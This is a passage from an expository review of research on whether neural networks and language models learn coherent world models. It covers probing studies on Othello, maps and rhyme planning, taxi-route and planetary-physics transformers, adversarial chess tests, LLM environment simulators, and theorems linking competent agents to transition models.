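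Information about which rules apply forms mainly in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers. The researchers tested this on openings that were legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant where only the end discs change colour. Among next moves that were legal in just one of the games, those legal in ordinary Othello at first received 48 per cent of the probability. By changing the activity of a small circuit in these layers, the researchers could raise that share to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent. The network therefore represents the board's format partly separately from the choice of rules, which researchers can change directly.

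The game with disappearing discs gave a different result. After about 12 moves, random games of that variant are almost never legal in ordinary Othello, so an ideal predictor given a sequence that is legal in both games would be nearly certain it came from ordinary Othello. Consistent with this, probes of the network read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent, although the moves determine both equally.

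Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the original Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves over a whole game. It rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate found by Li and colleagues, who counted only the most likely move. But if a program drew its moves at random from the network's probabilities, as programs usually do when they generate text, about one in 14 would be illegal at that stage.

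Cao and colleagues also fed the network illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves, and could distinguish three kinds of illegal move from one another, namely playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces and moving out of turn. A cruder detector, which used no labels, measured only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, it ranked them correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network evidently holds information about the rules as well as the position, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether changing that information changes its moves.

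### Maps in language models

Researchers can't look for a single board in a language model, so they have started with facts they can check. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the location of a named place from Llama 2's activations, and that the model also represents when things happened. Many people took this as evidence that the model contains a map.

Place names such as "Wolverhampton" and "Vladivostok" reveal a good deal about location. Garg measured how much by predicting coordinates from short strings of letters in each name and calculating $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. Letters alone reached 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes recovered between 63 and 77 per cent of the remaining variation, so most of the large-scale map is still there after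 correcting for names. This isn't true of the New York City map, where letters reached 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama model and 0.36 on the largest. Those scores are too close to the letters-only result to show anything beyond borough names and numbers.

The evidence in Garg's other cases ranges from very strong to nearly worthless. Marks and Tegmark had reported that models represent whether a statement is true. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers distinguished correct Spanish-to-English translations from incorrect ones with 97 per cent accuracy, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49 per cent. Probes for a user's age, gender and education scored between 94 and 98 per cent, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored between 92 and 98. The conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so they couldn't show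 whether the model represents them.

Learning a map of the world also differs from tracking the board in Othello-GPT. Vladivostok's location is fixed, so a model can learn it from thousands of documents, whereas Othello-GPT has to infer the state of the board from the moves in each new game. Finding coordinates with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model could keep track of somebody travelling between places.

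### Rhymes planned ahead

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a method called circuit tracing to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, represents something it hasn't yet written. In circuit tracing, researchers train auxiliary networks to reproduce the computation in parts of the model using features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others.

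In one test, researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance instead of looking for one at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that the model had also prepared "habit" as an alternative. When the researchers changed these features, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

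*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a stricter definition with two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Switching off the largest model's features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an", and in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, strengthening such features corrected many of the failures.

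Rhyming couplets were harder for these models. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They had planned the rhyme ahead, but hadn't chosen the preceding words to lead up to it. A model steered towards the new rhyme was just as likely to reach it from the original version of the second line as from the one it had written while steered. Another study, *What's the plan?* (2026), uses different measures and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so estimates of how common the ability is may depend on the measure.

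Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a particularly clear case of information that a model has but doesn't use. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model writes it. The probes worked well in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest models they tested from three families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen and Llama it almost never did, because these models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probes alone would have suggested that all three models were planning the rhyme at the line break.

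Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason backward planning develops late. In pretraining, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, even if it would have predicted different ones. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text still contains "an", and the model can still predict "accountant" from there. A model trained on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so they expect on-policy reinforcement learning to put more pressure on it to plan.

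## Whether the internal models are coherent or a patchwork

A probe checks one kind of fact at a time, such as which squares of a board are empty. The facts a network holds may still not fit together. Similarly, a visitor to a city can recognise every junction without knowing which streets connect them, and will manage well until a familiar road closes. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues have made the strongest case that networks trained on sequences often have this problem. They argue that these networks have a patchwork of useful rules rather than a single model that could serve a new task.

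### A taxi model of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They used records of where real taxi rides began and ended to generate routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the transformers never saw the map. One was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that varied as they might in traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

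By the usual measures, all three did very well. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. For pairs of places that weren't in the training data, they gave valid routes in 96 to 99 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then generated 6,400 routes with the random-walk network and drew the map that those routes implied. Their drawing program used real streets wherever it could, and when a route turned where no street exists, it added the imaginary street that made the largest number of remaining turns possible. The map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Random errors alone don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers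 randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of trips the network completed without an illegal turn.

| Turns replaced | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
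|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The figure of 69 per cent overstates how well the network handled detours. The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with one turn in a hundred replaced, roughly two-thirds of trips would have had no detour. The network seems to have completed those and failed on nearly all the others.

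### Same place, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why legal next moves are weak evidence. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, and the players continue until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Their own tests compare whole continuations and are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. The theorem implies that if two situations really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

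The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same place and have the same final destination. The delivery robot can reach the lab through the office or the kitchen, and the same doors lead out of the lab in both cases, so a network that tracks location should allow the same continuations after both routes. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route, and the network failed if it gave any step in them less than a 1 per cent probability after the other. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different places. Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network draws.

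A perfect map would score 1 on compression. The shortest-route network scored 0.10, the traffic network 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50. On distinction, the random-walk network was nearly perfect, but recall was only 0.20 for the shortest-route network and 0.24 for the traffic network.

The training data mattered even more in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT, the network whose internal board researchers can read and edit. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, and the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the first version finished 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, and the second only 5 per cent. Good players don't make pointless moves, so their games give a network little information for telling illegal moves from merely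 bad ones. Human-written text probably resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people mostly write about sensible actions.

Even an ideal predictor could get a low compression score. The way two players reached a position may reveal something about their style, so the predictor could rightly expect different moves on the same board. Differences in style don't justify the detour results, because whether a move is legal depends only on the board.

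Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21 per cent of the time. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

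### A good map that loses its place

The 2024 tests used only the networks' output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network, whose reconstructed map had looked strange, and found an accurate map there. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least nine times in ten. When they changed the stored position to a different intersection, the next turn suited the new position in more than half of the trials for 94 per cent of intersections.

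The network makes mistakes because it stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activation space, mostly within 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction for another intersection can become the most active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. This happens mostly in conditions that were rare in training. The trips used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves from their destinations, compared with 9 in training.

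Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by adding the correct position back into the network's activations after every move. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also found that the network had placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they examined from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a network represents its position incorrectly.

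This defence works for only one of the three networks. "Patchwork" seems a fair word for the shortest-route network, in which just 12.7 per cent of intersections met the nine-in-ten standard. A probe could predict where a turn would lead for 23.5 per cent of the streets tested, against 89.2 per cent in the random-walk network. The shortest-route network does have a "goal compass", a representation of the direction of the destination, which it uses to steer. The compass and a knowledge of common routes are evidently enough for it to find the shortest path 97 per cent of the time, but they don't let it recover from one wrong turn.

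Better training objectives may make internal models more coherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. This raised compression on the taxi data to 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues found that the same method improved the encoding of streets from 82 to 95 per cent. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks that learned to predict several tokens at once also did better on compression, but were slightly worse at distinguishing different states.

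### Extrapolating from a hundred examples

A coherent model should be useful for more than the task that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by teaching trained networks new tasks from very small datasets. A small dataset doesn't determine the answers for new cases, so the answers a network gives there reveal its inductive bias. Suppose somebody tells the robot that the room it reached through the office has a blue carpet. If the robot has a floor plan, it will expect a blue carpet when it reaches the same room through the kitchen.

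For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and recorded its guesses for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The first measure is how consistently the network gives the same answer for sequences that lead to the same board. The second is how much its answers differ for sequences that lead to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always answered 0 would be perfect on the first and useless on the second.

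A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart. A transformer that started the new tasks from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures learning the game did not help. The trained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found the same grouping in the taxi network, where it is somewhat useful because confusing two intersections with the same exits rarely causes an illegal turn.

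Other results in the same paper are more favourable to pretraining. The researchers trained networks to tell which player had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that started from random weights. Pretraining on the game had evidently taught the transformer something reusable about the board that the hundred-example test didn't detect.

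The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

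$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points and scaled it so that each planet's largest force was 1. The network then had to get only two things right, that the force points towards the sun and that it falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Its predictions were poor.

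They then fine-tuned it on thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces it predicted. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answer from the most similar known cases. The same search, applied to that method's predictions, recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

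A search that has to fit bad predictions will return some odd formula, and a different one for each sample, so the five formulas shouldn't be read as laws the network has learned. The control is more informative because it shows that the examples were sufficient for anything that already described the planets in terms of mass, distance and velocity, which the network apparently didn't do.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's trajectory and ten of its 450 force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, and it measured whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity, which is harder than applying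 a named law.

### Kepler or Newton

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. A model can predict orbits successfully using either the ellipses or the force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer hadn't learned Newton's force and traced the failure to three design choices.

The first was the treatment of numbers. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Tokens start with random representations, so two neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data that they are close. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear fit between its tokens and the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86. The network had learned the rough layout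 of space, but a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. With positions this imprecise, it can't calculate distances accurately, let alone their squares.

In smaller experiments, they measured how the quality of the spatial map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\; D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Vafa and colleagues had tried the alternative, feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues showed that this was because small errors build up as the network takes its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to correct such errors and predicted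 better than the token version at every amount of data they tried.

Forces still didn't emerge fully, and the remaining obstacle was the attention window. For short time steps, Newtonian motion obeys

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $x_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out $a_t$. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. With a window of 2, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a window of 100 the figures were reversed, at about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

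This gives some support to general-purpose training, because the network was an ordinary transformer that learned only to predict positions, without being given a formula for gravity. The blurred map was also a handicap, so the 2025 result doesn't show that such training can never find forces.

On the main point, though, the reply supports the criticism more than it rebuts it. The long-window, Keplerian network predicted better, so a developer who judged only by prediction error would have kept it. Liu and colleagues chose a window of 2 because they already knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two positions. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know which constraint to impose, although the idea that the near future depends on the recent past is much more general than a law of gravity. Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers must constrain the architecture if they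 want the network to find mechanisms.

Liu and colleagues found forces with probes. Unlike Vafa, they didn't test whether the network could learn to output forces from a few examples. By the equation above, the acceleration is a weighted sum of the next position and the last two, so an accurate network with a window of 2 almost has to contain it. Newton's way should be more useful when something breaks the pattern, for instance if a passing star knocks a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to cope much better with such changes, but they offer this as speculation.

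### Forcing an illegal move

Average accuracy can hide gaps that a determined opponent would find. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if its move is legal after every possible legal sequence. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. At 99.98 per cent, a model that makes 75 moves per game would make an illegal move about once in 67 games.

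An adversary played White against each model, making only legal moves, and won if the model made an illegal one. The strongest version of the adversary chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound, meaning that none always played legally. Against a model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, the adversary won from 97 per cent of starting positions.

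A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much sturdier, in apparent contrast to the Othello result, but this depended on familiar openings. The adversary beat it less than 40 per cent of the time, but that rose to 67, 79 and 86 per cent when the game began with 20, 40 and 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model of good players puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible moves, which keep the game close to positions it knows.

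Many models also failed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, even though the rules of chess don't change with the move number.

Probes could read the board from these chess models, but the models seemed to make little use of it. One adversary chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, and it was often no better at forcing illegal moves than an opponent that moved at random. When it did force one from the models with the most training data, the move was also illegal on the probe's board more than 80 per cent of the time. However, these probes read only the last layer, where a network's choice of move is largely fixed. Researchers changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing earlier layers, so the chess models may use a board in earlier layers that this experiment didn't probe.

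Soundness is a strict standard, and the adversary can see the model's probabilities for every reply, which is an unusual advantage. Its success rate measures how easily someone can find a gap in the model, not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Against random opponents in familiar openings, the Lichess model made an illegal move in 11 per cent of games.

### Language models as simulators

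Apart from the puzzle solvers and the three networks given planetary data, all the networks in these experiments learned from a single narrow domain, and most of them saw only lists of moves. Language models are trained on text that describes what actions lead to, and Zhu notes that further training on records of interaction can improve their predictions of consequences. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this improvement. It tested language models as transition models in the strict sense, by giving them the history of an interaction and an action and asking for the environment's exact reply.

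Three of the five environments follow fixed rules: a simulated household (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld) and a text adventure (TextWorld). The other two are a shopping site (WebShop) and software tools. Without training for the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the simulated household's exact response 65 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent after seeing three examples. In the science environment, the examples raised its accuracy from 57 to 73 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, reached 99.9 per cent in the household and 98.6 per cent in the science environment after fine-tuning on 40,000 recorded interactions for each. It reached 79 per cent on the shopping site and 49 per cent on the software tools.

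Errors could still build up over a long task, so Li and colleagues let AI agents work inside the simulated environment and then replayed their actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' normal success rate in the real environment. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the household, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for the text adventure, but 0.67 for the shopping site, where the simulator had to generate search results. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for the GPT-4o agent from 0.56 to nearly 1. The household simulator also worked well with new layouts and room types, so it hadn't just memorised the rooms in its training data.

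These simulators are useful even where imperfect. Before an agent paid for an item on the shopping site, it could use the simulator to check whether the purchase would complete the task. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29 to 35 per cent. In the published version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report a 15 per cent gain in the science environment when an agent learned to predict its surroundings before reinforcement learning began.

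This is the best evidence here that a general-purpose network can hold a coherent model of an environment, but these networks had help that the taxi networks lacked. They were trained to predict the result of each action, and in the household and science environments the simulator started with a full description of the initial state. Nobody has yet tested such a simulator with an adversary like the chess one. The ratio of success rates is also a weak test, because it can be close to 1 even if the agent succeeds on different tasks in the two settings.

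Training data also mattered here. A science simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour was unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, with a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same amount of data from four different agents raised this ratio to 0.81, though it lowered the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.92 to 0.82. The gain for the weaker agent fits the Othello results. A weak agent tries things that a competent one never would, and a simulator trained only on competent behaviour has little evidence about what those actions lead to.

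## Whether competent action requires a world model

A network that simulates a shop or a household has to predict the results of actions, but a system that only has to act well may not need to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that much intelligent behaviour needs no such predictions. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

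### Robots with and without maps

Brooks's best example was Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from people's desks. Its control modules sent each other no messages, so the module that used a laser to line the robot up with a can didn't signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore take a can someone handed to it as readily as one it had found. Brooks saw this as an advantage of having no internal expectations about what would happen next. The robot could exploit a lucky accident, and it could react at once if something came towards it.

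Another of the lab's robots, Toto, had a map made of small processes, one for each landmark it recognised, with links between neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from it along the links and steered the robot there. The researchers later added expectations about which landmark should come next, which helped Toto find its place again after getting lost. Brooks objected to central, symbolic models more than to models in general, and the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his complaint about critics who missed this.

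The robot Herbert did its one job without a map, while Toto, which could be sent to many destinations, used one. Two examples can't establish that a robot with more goals needs a map, but a theorem published 35 years later suggests that the range of goals does matter.

### The theorem

An earlier attempt, the good regulator theorem of 1970, proves much less than is often claimed, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. It is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that the best controller always does the same thing in the same state, and it counts that rule as a model. Even a rule of doing the same thing in every state would count as a model by this definition.

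Their own theorem concerns transition models. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must have at least two actions to choose from. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.

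A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the lab, then to the kitchen", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent with failure rate $\delta$, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

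Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. Write $P$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ for the estimate. Then

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.053 at depth 201.

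### Reading a probability off a choice

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the delivery robot's lab door sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The experimenter doesn't know this figure and gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, in which case the door must then open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turn right first, in which case the door must open more than $k$ times. The robot has to make all ten pushes either way, so the only decision that matters is the first turn.

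With $k = 6$, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35, so the robot should turn right. With $k = 7$, that probability rises to 0.62, and it should turn left. The experimenter raises $k$ from zero, sees the robot switch at 7, and estimates $P$ as 7/10. In general, the switch occurs at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of pushes times $P$.

An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it may choose the worse option only when that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That condition holds at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but not at 5 or 8, so the switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes narrow the range. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds one more, so depth 51 corresponds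 to 25 pushes and depth 201 to 100.

Even a poor agent has to contain a good model if its goals are deep enough. With $\delta = 0.9$, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at depth 2,001 the error for $P = 0.5$ is at most 0.05.

Rare events are an exception. If the door jams once in a thousand pushes, the bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 201 is 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. In 100 pushes the most likely number of jams is zero, so a robot that treated jams as impossible would make the same choices as one that knew the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions. Such a model would leave out events that a robot would rarely have met in training.

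### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. The robot might have to choose between pushing the door, which works with probability 0.7, and using its shoulder, which works with probability 0.4. It should push, but it should also push if the probabilities were 0.07 and 0.04, so its choice shows only which action is more likely to work, not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't contain any information about the size of a transition probability. If every action in an environment has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

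Robots like Herbert are consistent with this. Each of Herbert's reflexes responded to the robot's current situation, and the designers had arranged them so that one reflex left the robot in a position that triggered the next. The designers had done the planning, and they had done it for a single task.

### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and then extracted a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Goals deeper than that made almost no difference, presumably because the remaining error came from what the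 agents had not learned about the environment.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The low errors are therefore a good sign that the method tolerates agents that are competent only on average. However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a table of transitions and planned with it, although the extraction method used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that researchers know is there. It didn't test an agent trained without a model, which is the case people disagree about.

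### Agents that gamble or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models do when they pick words, and to agents that can't see the full state of the world, which includes every real agent.

For agents that act at random, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate is below 0.5. A robot that decided every left-or-right bet by tossing a coin would win half the time. Even a perfect policy can only win every time, so the robot's failure rate would never exceed 0.5, although its choices contained no information. Below that limit, the experimenter looks for the point where the robot starts to turn left more often than right, but the guarantee is weaker than before. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most 0.19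 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201.

The result for agents with limited sight holds even if all the rooms look identical and the robot can't tell whether the door has opened. The robot can make the right first turn and then move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually push the door ten times. It may achieve its goal without knowing it has. It must still know how often the door opens to choose the right turn, but it doesn't need to be able to navigate.

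Cifuentes acknowledges how much the result depends on the set-up. If the goals were about what the robot observes, a robot that always observed the same thing could achieve them perfectly without any information about the building. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Real instructions usually have deadlines, and people usually want to be able to see that a job is done, so the extension applies less well to real agents than its title suggests.

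Cifuentes also reduced what the agent has to be good at. With 25 pushes, the original bets involve over 33 million acceptable sequences of outcomes. The new proof only requires the agent to choose between two sequences, such as "the door opens three times running" and "the door stays shut five times running". The robot's preference shows whether $P^3$ or $(1-P)^5$ is larger, and enough such comparisons determine $P$.

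### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's premise is close to its conclusion, because the goals in the proof are bets on transition probabilities, and an agent that reliably wins such bets must know those probabilities. An example is making a door open at most 17 times in 25, which is not something a delivery robot is normally asked to do. A robot might succeed at every errand it was given and still lose these bets, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of goals would also be sufficient, but leave finding them to future work.

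Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but it couldn't exist in practice because the number of possible goals grows far too fast. By Cifuentes's count, the delivery robot's four rooms and two doors already allow more than $2^{65{,}536}$ goals of depth two. A real agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something much more compact, and a transition model is the obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

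The theorem assumes that probabilities never change, so it does not cover the locked door. An agent can satisfy it perfectly in a building where every door works and still fail when one doesn't. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that adapting to a large enough range of changes in the environment requires a causal model. Suppose a red light is always on when the lab door is locked. A robot with accurate transition probabilities can predict one from the other, but it may not represent whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light. It needs that information only when the environment changes, for example when somebody replaces the bulb.

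For language models, the theorem is more useful in reverse. If an agent's choices imply that a door opens 70 per cent of the time when it opens half the time, the error of 0.2 is above the bound for depth 51 and $\delta = 0.1$, so there must be some goal of that depth at which the agent fails too often. The taxi network trained on shortest routes fits this pattern, with its poor map and its failures after a single forced detour. Nobody has measured $\delta$ for a commercial language model across all goals of a given depth, and there are too many goals to measure it completely.

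Richens and colleagues argue that their result supports building explicit world models, as LeCun recommends, because a designer who avoids the problem of learning a model will have to face it later. Someone who prefers model-free training could draw the opposite conclusion, that there is no need to build a model in because any agent that becomes competent will have learned one. The theorem doesn't favour either conclusion. It does count against the hope, which Richens and colleagues trace to Brooks, that a general agent could skip learning how the world works. They add that in domains too complex to model in advance, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts, which is close to Sutton's position.

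### Planning inside networks that nobody taught to plan

Finding out whether a network uses a world model requires looking inside it. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps. Unlike MuZero or Dreamer, the agent has no separate transition model. Using probes, the researchers found representations of the directions in which the agent would later move and push boxes. Editing these representations changed what the agent did. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to do better when given extra time to compute before moving.

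A 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents future moves. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the network can choose a move without this search. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe of its internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Altering the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

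Both studies are good evidence that a network without a built-in planner can do more than react, because the edits changed what the networks did. The chess result is weaker evidence about model-free learning, since Leela's network learned partly from the results of the program's own search and may have learned to plan from them. Both games also have fixed rules, and the networks had trained on an enormous number of positions.

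### Learning a strange environment by acting in it

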